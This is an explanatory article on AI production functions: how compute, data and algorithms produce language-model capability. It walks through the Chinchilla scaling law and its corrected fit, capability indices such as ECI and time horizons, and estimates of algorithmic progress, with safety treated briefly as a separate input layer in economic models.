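# The AI production function: how compute, data, algorithms and safety effort produce AI capabilities and safety

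## What an AI production function is

An AI production function is a model of how much AI capability or safety developers get from given amounts of computing power, data, research and safety work. The idea comes from economics, where a production function gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs.

A wheat farm turns land, labour and fertiliser into grain. In an invented example, a farmer with a fixed field and crew harvests 10 tonnes of wheat with 1 tonne of fertiliser, 20 with 4, and 30 with 9, so the harvest grows with the square root of the fertiliser. Economists describe this relation with an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Here the elasticity is one half, so 1 percent more fertiliser gives about 0.5 percent more wheat. An elasticity below 1 means diminishing returns. The farmer needs 3 extra tonnes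 of fertiliser for the second ten tonnes of wheat and 5 extra tonnes for the third ten.

Inputs can substitute for or complement each other. Two brands of fertiliser are substitutes, because more of one can replace the other. Seed and land are complements, because extra seed does nothing for a farmer who has run out of field. Researchers and chips can be complements too. If every experiment takes one week of a researcher's time and 1,000 hours on a chip, a team with 10 researcher-weeks and 5,000 chip-hours can run five experiments, and doubling its staff would not let it run more. Most real cases lie between these extremes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

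### What Dafoe asked for

Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018), written at the University of Oxford, used the phrase "AI production function" for models of AI progress as a function of compute (the arithmetic that computers carry out), talent, data, investment, time and earlier achievements. Dafoe described a simpler strategy of finding a steady trend in one input, such as computing power per dollar, and extending it.

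Dafoe wanted to know how far performance scales with training time, data and compute, how quickly a newcomer could buy those things, and whether it could leapfrog the leaders. Researchers could also use a model of this kind to identify the likely bottleneck, the input whose shortage most limits progress, and to assess whether capabilities might jump suddenly. He mentioned a fairly simple change to an algorithm that had massively improved performance at Atari games, and thought it plausible that many more such changes remained to be found.

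Dafoe also wanted predictions that could fail. Experts at the time occasionally made forecasts, but nobody measured how accurate they were, and the experts perhaps changed their minds informally. He proposed a model that would, for example, use past performance and trends in inputs to predict how long it will take AI to surpass people at a given task. Such models would be a forecasting tool if they worked, and if they failed, he wrote, "we will have hard evidence of our ignorance."

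### Three layers

Researchers have since built parts of what Dafoe described, and the parts fit together as three layers:

- **Capability.** Training compute, data and algorithms produce a trained model that can do certain things. Training is the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data. The basic equation of this layer is the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a language model's prediction error to compute and data.
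- **Research.** Human researchers, AI systems that work as researchers, and experiment compute (research runs that do not directly produce a released model) yield better algorithms.
- **Safety.** Compute, staff and time spent on safety make AI systems less likely to cause harm.

A more capable model can do more of the research, so the output of the capability layer becomes an input to the research layer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of models of this loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. Safety work also competes with other uses for chips. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory divides one supply of compute among customers, capability research and safety research, so more for one use leaves less for the others.

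For a long time, the safety layer had a separate literature. Dafoe, for example, described an "AI production function" in a chapter on assessing AI progress and a "safety production function" in a later chapter on AI safety. The safety function's inputs also include compute, money and talent, along with time for evaluation, limits on what the deployed system can do, and norms and institutions that help people report risks. Dafoe cared about the shape of this function because much of governance depends on it. If developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10 percent of the cost of building the system, the problem looks manageable. On the most pessimistic view he listed, safety costs more than all of development, perhaps much more. He also allowed for the possibility that safety depends steeply on time, so that a problem that is almost impossible to solve at first would be solved by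 two years of work on the finished system.

The separation arose partly from the questions earlier modellers asked. Game theorists who followed Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in studying AI races wanted to know when rivalry tempts developers to neglect safety, so they could take each developer's capability as given. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, objected that developers have to produce their capability with compute and staff, and wrote one production function for performance and another for safety. In the growth models that Gan (2026) surveys in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner weigh safety against consumption, but they don't model a laboratory deciding how to use its chips.

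A shortage of measurements mattered at least as much. Jensen and colleagues could cite a series of experiments to support their assumption that performance rises as a power of compute. They assumed a similar law for safety, but conceded that far less research existed and pointed to results on a few safety benchmarks. Safety research is also hard to define. As Gan notes, outsiders may struggle to tell it from capability research, and genuine safety work can make models more capable. This makes it hard to measure how much effort went into safety, which anyone estimating the safety layer from data needs to know.

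The split also remains in the work of Cunningham and colleagues. Their equations include capability, algorithms, several kinds of compute, data, labour and economic output, but no variable for safety. They mention misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, only when discussing consequences, where they say that faster progress would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

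### Stocks, flows and effective compute

Algorithmic improvements accumulate, so we need to distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, such as the grain in a barn, and a flow is the change over a period, such as the grain added by this year's harvest. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is a stock, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If A is set to 1 in 2019, it reached 700 in 2026, growing about 2.5-fold a year. The flow is the improvement that researchers add over a period. If every researcher stopped work tomorrow, the flow would end, but developers could still train models with the existing stock.

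Better algorithms and more compute can substitute for each other, and effective compute usually combines them as a product, A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gave growth rates for both in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. Training compute for notable models was growing about 4-fold a year. The compute needed for a given performance was falling about 3-fold a year, so A was tripling. At these rates, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year (4 × 3) and about 144-fold over two years. After one year, a developer could build a model that would have taken about 12 times the previous year's compute with the old algorithms.

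The factors multiply, so they are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, as Sevilla recommends. The 4-fold rise from compute is 0.60 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the 3-fold rise from algorithms is 0.48, so compute accounts for about 56 percent of the growth and algorithms for about 44 percent.

The 3-fold figure for algorithmic progress is much less certain than the 4-fold figure for compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of building a model. If compute grows 4-fold a year, effective compute would grow between 6-fold and 40-fold. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. There is evidence against this assumption, and where it fails, A is no longer a single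 number.

### Two scales for capability

Inputs have natural units such as operations, dollars and people. Capability has none, and this causes more trouble than one might expect.

A benchmark, which is a standard test with a score, covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark and a slope α for each benchmark, using the equation

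score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73 percent if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent if it is two units above.

Capability and difficulty enter the equation only through the difference C − D, so the predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every slope is halved. The zero and the unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, and the published ECI uses another scaling. Percentage differences between models depend on where the zero is set. On the original scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66 percent higher. If the zero were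 10 units lower, their capabilities would be 11.60 and 12.65, a difference of 9 percent.

A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is relatively good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fitted equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Minutes have a true zero, so percentage changes in the time horizon are meaningful. The two measures agree fairly well. In a fit by Ho and colleagues, their capability score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. One more unit of capability corresponds to a horizon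 about 40 times as long, and by this conversion the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is a 48-fold increase.

An elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, so its size depends on the scale the modeller picks for capability. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, so each additional ECI point multiplies capability by the same factor. With this definition, the elasticity of capability to training compute is about 6.5. A year of 12-fold growth in effective compute then adds 6.5 × ln 12, or about 16 ECI points. They report the same gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

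An elasticity of 6.5 does not show increasing returns, because its size depends on the scale used to measure capability. Measuring capability as e^(ECI/10) would have given 0.65 from the same data. The time horizon gives a different figure again. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6. If the whole gain came from 12-fold growth in effective compute, the elasticity would be ln 7.6 / ln 12, or about 0.8. An elasticity of capability quoted without its scale is therefore no evidence about whether returns are diminishing.

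Some conclusions don't depend on the scale used to measure capability. One example is how much research speeds up when better algorithms produce better models. Shrinking the capability scale tenfold makes the effect of algorithms on capability look ten times smaller and the effect of capability on research look ten times larger, so the product of the two elasticities stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their condition for AI progress that keeps speeding up by itself depends on that product.

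### Why a trend line is not enough

Forecasting AI doesn't require a production function. Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year by three years and forecast a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it leaves out the drivers of the trend.

A production function can be used to estimate what happens when one driver changes, such as spending, which a trend line through past scores does not include. In the interview with Filan, Sevilla broke down the 4-fold yearly growth in training compute. Computing power per dollar rose by only about 35 percent a year. Longer training runs and less precise arithmetic helped a little, and most of the rest came from developers spending more. If spending stopped growing and the smaller contributions stopped too, training compute would grow 1.35-fold a year.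 If algorithms still improved 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 4-fold instead of 12-fold, and the yearly gain would fall from 16 ECI points to about 9. Even that estimate is probably too high, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

Dafoe thought that extending a trend works best when the input will reliably stay on trend and has a known link to the outcomes that matter. His own example shows how uncertain the first condition can be. In 2018 he cited an estimate that the compute behind leading AI systems had been doubling every 3.5 months, or growing nearly 11-fold a year. Sevilla's figure six years later was 4-fold a year. The two figures cover different sets of systems, so the comparison is loose, but a forecaster who had simply extended the earlier trend would probably have predicted far too much growth.

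Using a production function requires estimating it, which is difficult for AI because the inputs have rarely changed one at a time. An elasticity describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues cite simultaneous growth of 2- to 3-fold a year in the staff of leading laboratories and 3.3-fold in the world's stock of AI chips. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

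## Compute and data: the Chinchilla scaling law

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, varied model size and the amount of training text separately. They trained more than 400 language models and recorded how well each one predicted text. The resulting production function is named after Chinchilla, a large model they built to test it.

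### The formula

The formula has two inputs. The number of parameters, N, is the size of the model, counted in the adjustable numbers that training sets. The number of tokens, D, is the amount of training text, counted in words and fragments of words. (In the ECI equation, D meant a benchmark's difficulty.)

The output is the loss, a measure of prediction error. For each token in a text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then take minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 percent, and a better model has a lower loss. The formula is

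loss = c₀ + c₁ / N^p + c₂ / D^q.

Hoffmann and colleagues write E, A and B for the three constants, but E and A already stand for experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency.

The constant c₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can always predict a writer's next word. The term c₁/N^p is the loss added by the model's limited size, which remains however much text the model trains on, and c₂/D^q is the loss added by limited training text. If p is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size term by about 22 percent.

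The penalties add up, so a larger model can't remove the penalty for too little text. This makes size and data complements. If both exponents equal p, size and data combine as in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, with elasticity σ = 1/(1 + p), or about 0.74 when p is 0.35. Developers can replace some text with a larger model, but each further cut of the same amount of text requires a bigger increase in model size.

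### The best split of a compute budget

Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes T ≈ 6ND operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of training tokens.

To find the split with the lowest loss, substitute D = T/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives

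p × c₁ / N^p = q × c₂ / D^q.

The left side is what the developer gains, per percent, by making the model larger, and the right side is what the developer loses by giving up the same percentage of text. At the best split they cancel. Solving for the two inputs gives

N = G × (T/6)^(q/(p+q)) and D = (1/G) × (T/6)^(p/(p+q)),

where G = (p × c₁ / (q × c₂))^(1/(p+q)).

If p and q are about equal, both inputs grow with the square root of compute. Four times the compute then calls for twice the parameters and twice the tokens, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires c₂ to be about 2.85 times c₁ when both exponents are about 0.35.

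### The experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and text in three ways. First, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size for four lengths of time, and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size and the best amount of text both grew as T^0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Within a budget, larger models saw less text, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. This gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for text. Third, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs, which gave 0.46 and 0.54.

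These results contradicted the advice developers had been following. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it on a schedule over the course of training, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model. Losses measured partway through a long schedule were higher than those a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

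Developers had meanwhile trained very large models on fairly little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens, between 1 and 2 per parameter. The new estimates put the best size for Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent.

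This was a demanding test, because Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. But it was only one comparison between two large models. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law implies, so they might still be overestimating it.

### A faulty fit and its correction

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit of the loss formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

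The published constants fitted these runs badly. They also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The reported margin of error was far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent, and the replicators estimated that such a narrow interval would have required about 600,000 training runs.

One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped searching before it reached the best constants. The paper made the problem worse by printing an exponent of 0.2849 as 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

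With a proper fit, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

These constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and the other two methods. The exponent for model size becomes 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02. The correction therefore changed the formula considerably but not the practical advice. The individual constants are still uncertain. The standard error of c₂ is 1,293, more than half its value, because a larger c₂ combined with a larger q gives nearly the same losses. The method with nine fixed budgets may also have faults. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in that method.

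Here is what the corrected formula gives for models with the dimensions of Gopher and Chinchilla:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla loses a little performance from its smaller size but gains more from its additional data. Its training compute is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. For that budget, the equations for the best split give 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, so Chinchilla was very close to the optimum.

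The formula also gives the return to compute. If the developer always picks the best split, the sum of the two penalties shrinks in proportion to T^−0.18. Ten times Chinchilla's compute would cut that sum by a third and lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.921, a drop of less than 3 percent. A small drop in loss doesn't necessarily mean a small gain in capability, because loss alone doesn't show what a model can do.

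### From loss to capability

Cunningham and colleagues relate compute to capability directly, without using the loss. They fit a straight line to Epoch AI's data on released models, with ECI as a function of the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope is the elasticity of 6.5 mentioned earlier, so doubling compute is associated with 4.5 more ECI points and a tenfold increase with 15. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap that corresponds to about 22 times the compute on this line. When the index came out, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so ten times the compute would mean a horizon about 8 times as long.

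Nothing in the construction of the index forces such a relationship, because the fit, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, assumes nothing about compute.

The slope is a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report it without a sample size or margin of error, and METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a summary of their paper, calls the calibration that uses it "very loose". The data also have a large gap. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI staff member noted that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and these include many of the most capable models.

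Models trained with the same compute can also get very different scores. Some of this difference is measurement error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90 percent interval from 133.0 to 138.0, which is wider than the gain from doubling compute. Much of the rest comes from what developers do after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models that started from the same base model, and therefore the same initial compute, but were then trained further in different ways. It found outliers in every model family, so it estimates a high percentile of the scores at each level of compute instead of the average or the maximum.

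Single benchmarks show a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 operations. Accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by about 17 points, though the data were much noisier. On both tests, newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute.

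That last finding suggests that the slope of 6.5 may be too high. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so fitting one line to all of them can attribute algorithmic gains to compute. Comparing models within a family avoids this because they share algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues did so for three generations of Meta's Llama models and found slopes of 0.12 to 0.20 on their original scale. Converted using the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that is roughly 3 to 6 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute. The conversion is approximate and each family had only four models, but all three slopes are below 6.5. At a slope of 4.5, ten times the compute would add about 10 points instead of 15.

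The straight-line shape is better supported than the slope. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. When each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the top.

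### When text runs short

Every training run behind the Chinchilla law used less than one pass over its dataset, so the models never saw the same text twice. The law therefore describes the case where a developer can always get new text.

Under the scaling law, a developer with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would reach a loss of 1.886 by splitting that compute optimally between a larger model and more training text. If the developer couldn't get more text than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would not get the loss below 1.892.

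The supply of text is large but finite. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens will be available for training, counting images, audio and video as well as text. Filtering out bad data would reduce that number. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the best amount of data to train on doubles each year, so it would reach the high end of Epoch AI's range between five and six years after the low end.

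Developers can also train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over a text help almost as much as fresh text. The benefit of further passes fades and eventually disappears. The paper's scaling law keeps the Chinchilla form but replaces D with a smaller number that discounts the repeats.

The quality of data matters as well as the quantity. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of ordinary training text to give a one-time boost. They think developers might find it easier to expand the supply of data for later stages of training, perhaps with AI systems helping to produce it. They found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data,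 so outsiders cannot say how much capability an extra dollar spent on data adds.

### Reinforcement learning

The Chinchilla law covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Because the aim is now to succeed at the task, loss on ordinary text is no longer the right measure of output.

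This mattered less when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, because pre-training then took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now spend significant compute on later stages. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so the small model's own training compute understates the compute used to produce it.

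OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the highest ECI score in Epoch AI's data has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6 points a year. This difference somewhat overstates the effect of training models to reason, because developers moved their effort to reasoning models and might otherwise have improved non-reasoning models faster.

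Cunningham and colleagues write that scaling laws for reinforcement learning "remain largely unpublished", but there is at least one substantial exception. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as reinforcement-learning compute grows. The curve has a ceiling, a steepness and a midpoint, and the ceiling depends on the training method. The fitted curve gives the return to more compute for a particular method and set of tasks, but no law of this kind yet gives the best split of a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning for the leading models.

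### Training compute or inference compute

The best split in the Chinchilla law minimises the compute used for training, without counting the compute used to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter for this reason. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) points out that Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, while the optimum under the Chinchilla law is about 200 billion.

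The corrected formula predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3 8B, would reach a loss of about 2.02 using 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A model with the best split of compute between parameters and data would reach that loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, but it would have 34 billion parameters. The smaller model takes over five times as much compute to train and about a quarter as much to run, so its total compute is lower after about 11 trillion tokens of use. These are rough estimates, because they stretch the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and Llama 3 had newer algorithms and different data. Sardana and Frankle (2023) worked out how to choose the split to account for the compute used to run the model as well.

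Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, which lets it work longer or make several attempts. Cunningham and colleagues describe the work of AI systems as C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is inference compute and γ determines how much inference compute a gain in capability can replace. They derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, with capability measured as e^ECI. Combined with the slope of 6.5, this implies that a tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 10- to 90-fold increase in inference compute. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

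The exchange also depends on the cost of each kind of compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The cost of longer runs is therefore falling faster than the growth in raw computing power alone would explain.

For long tasks there is now a fitted formula. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) relates a model's score, between 0 and 1, to its running time t:

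score / (1 − score) = m × (t / t₀)^κ,

where t₀ is the time of the first measurement, and m and κ depend on the model and the type of task. Suppose κ is 0.5. Running four times as long then doubles the left side, which lifts a score of 50 percent to 67 percent but a score of 90 percent only to 95. In eight of ten task categories this curve fitted better than a straight line in the logarithm of time. Since κ differs between models and between types of task, there is no single rate at which longer runs can replace training compute.

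## Algorithms: measuring the progress that compute does not explain

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually infer it the way economists infer productivity. Economists estimate how much a country's output should have grown given the growth in its machines and labour, and attribute the rest, called the Solow residual, to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same procedure for AI. They use a scaling law to estimate the capability that extra compute would have produced with unchanged algorithms, and count any further gain as algorithmic progress. If capability is proportional to algorithmic efficiency (A) times compute (T), and compute rises 4-fold while capability rises 12-fold, then algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

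The residual includes everything missing from the compute figures. Cleaner training text raises it, as do inflated benchmark scores and compute estimates that are too low for newer models.

The first estimates for AI came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, instead fitted a statistical model to over a hundred published systems and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

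### The first estimate for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the statistical approach to language models. Its dataset contains more than 400 models with test results on two collections of Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. For about 231 of them, it includes the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. The data cover 2012 to 2023.

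They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of algorithmic progress. The formula then becomes

loss = c₁ / N_eff^p + c₂ / D_eff^q.

They dropped the constant c₀, which their data could not pin down, after checking that it made little difference to the rate of progress.

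Training compute is proportional to N × D, the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If better algorithms raise the value of a parameter at rate a and the value of a token at rate b, they raise effective compute at rate a + b. For example, suppose the value of a parameter doubles every 24 months and the value of a token doubles every 12 months. In 24 months, effective compute doubles once from parameters and twice from tokens, which is three doublings, or one every 8 months.

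The actual fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of 2.7-fold a year (range 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which later writers round to 3. The choice of formula added uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and the estimates from the ten best ranged from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated the shares of progress due to compute and algorithms in two ways. First, they extended the trend in algorithmic progress over 2014 to 2023, which gives a 22,000-fold gain. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute accounts for 58 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Second, they calculated Shapley values, which average the improvement from each change over every possible order of introducing the changes. By this method, compute and data scaling accounted for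 60 to 95 percent of the gains, depending on which two models they compared. Algorithms contributed about 33 percent of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2018 transformer, but only 7 percent of the improvement from that transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, so they think the algorithmic share fell mostly because developers increased compute so quickly.

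The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced designs such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Ho and colleagues estimated that the switch improved performance as much as using about 7 times the compute would have, equivalent to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

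No pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, and they warned that some innovations might work only at large scale. How laboratories choose their inputs can also bias the estimates. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a laboratory with unusually good algorithms may need less data to beat its rivals. In a dataset of published models, extra data then looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

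There is some evidence of this. Experiments with fixed algorithms found a data exponent q of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so a rough correction would make the growth rate nine times smaller. Applying it to all of the 2.7-fold yearly growth would leave only about 12 percent a year. Whitfill doesn't put much weight on this number, because the two studies differ in many other ways. The bias could also go the other way if the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data. He suggests experiments in which researchers set the compute and algorithms themselves.

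### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first tried ablation, which means removing or replacing one component at a time. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in an older version of a component, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

The gains were small. A newer way of encoding word positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple calculation each artificial neuron performs) cut it by a factor of 1.17. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, cut it by a factor of 1.87. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5 percent.

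The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for all changes since the LSTM gives a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the full modern transformer achieved only a 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the newer engine contributed. Even with generous allowances for innovations they couldn't test, they estimated a total saving of about 76-fold at this scale, far below 22,000-fold.

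They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see whether the gap changes with compute. The fitted curves are

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / T^0.093 and LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / T^0.067.

The transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The other changes to transformers since 2017 barely affected the exponent.

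The move from Kaplan's advice on model size and data to the Chinchilla law also depends on scale. The two recommendations perform similarly for small training runs and diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a factor of 352.
- The Chinchilla correction gives 3.7.
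- Everything else they counted gives 2.6.

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two items account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues give slightly higher rates from this work, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. An earlier version of the research, one of several, extrapolated to about 10^23 operations and found a gain of over 20,000-fold.

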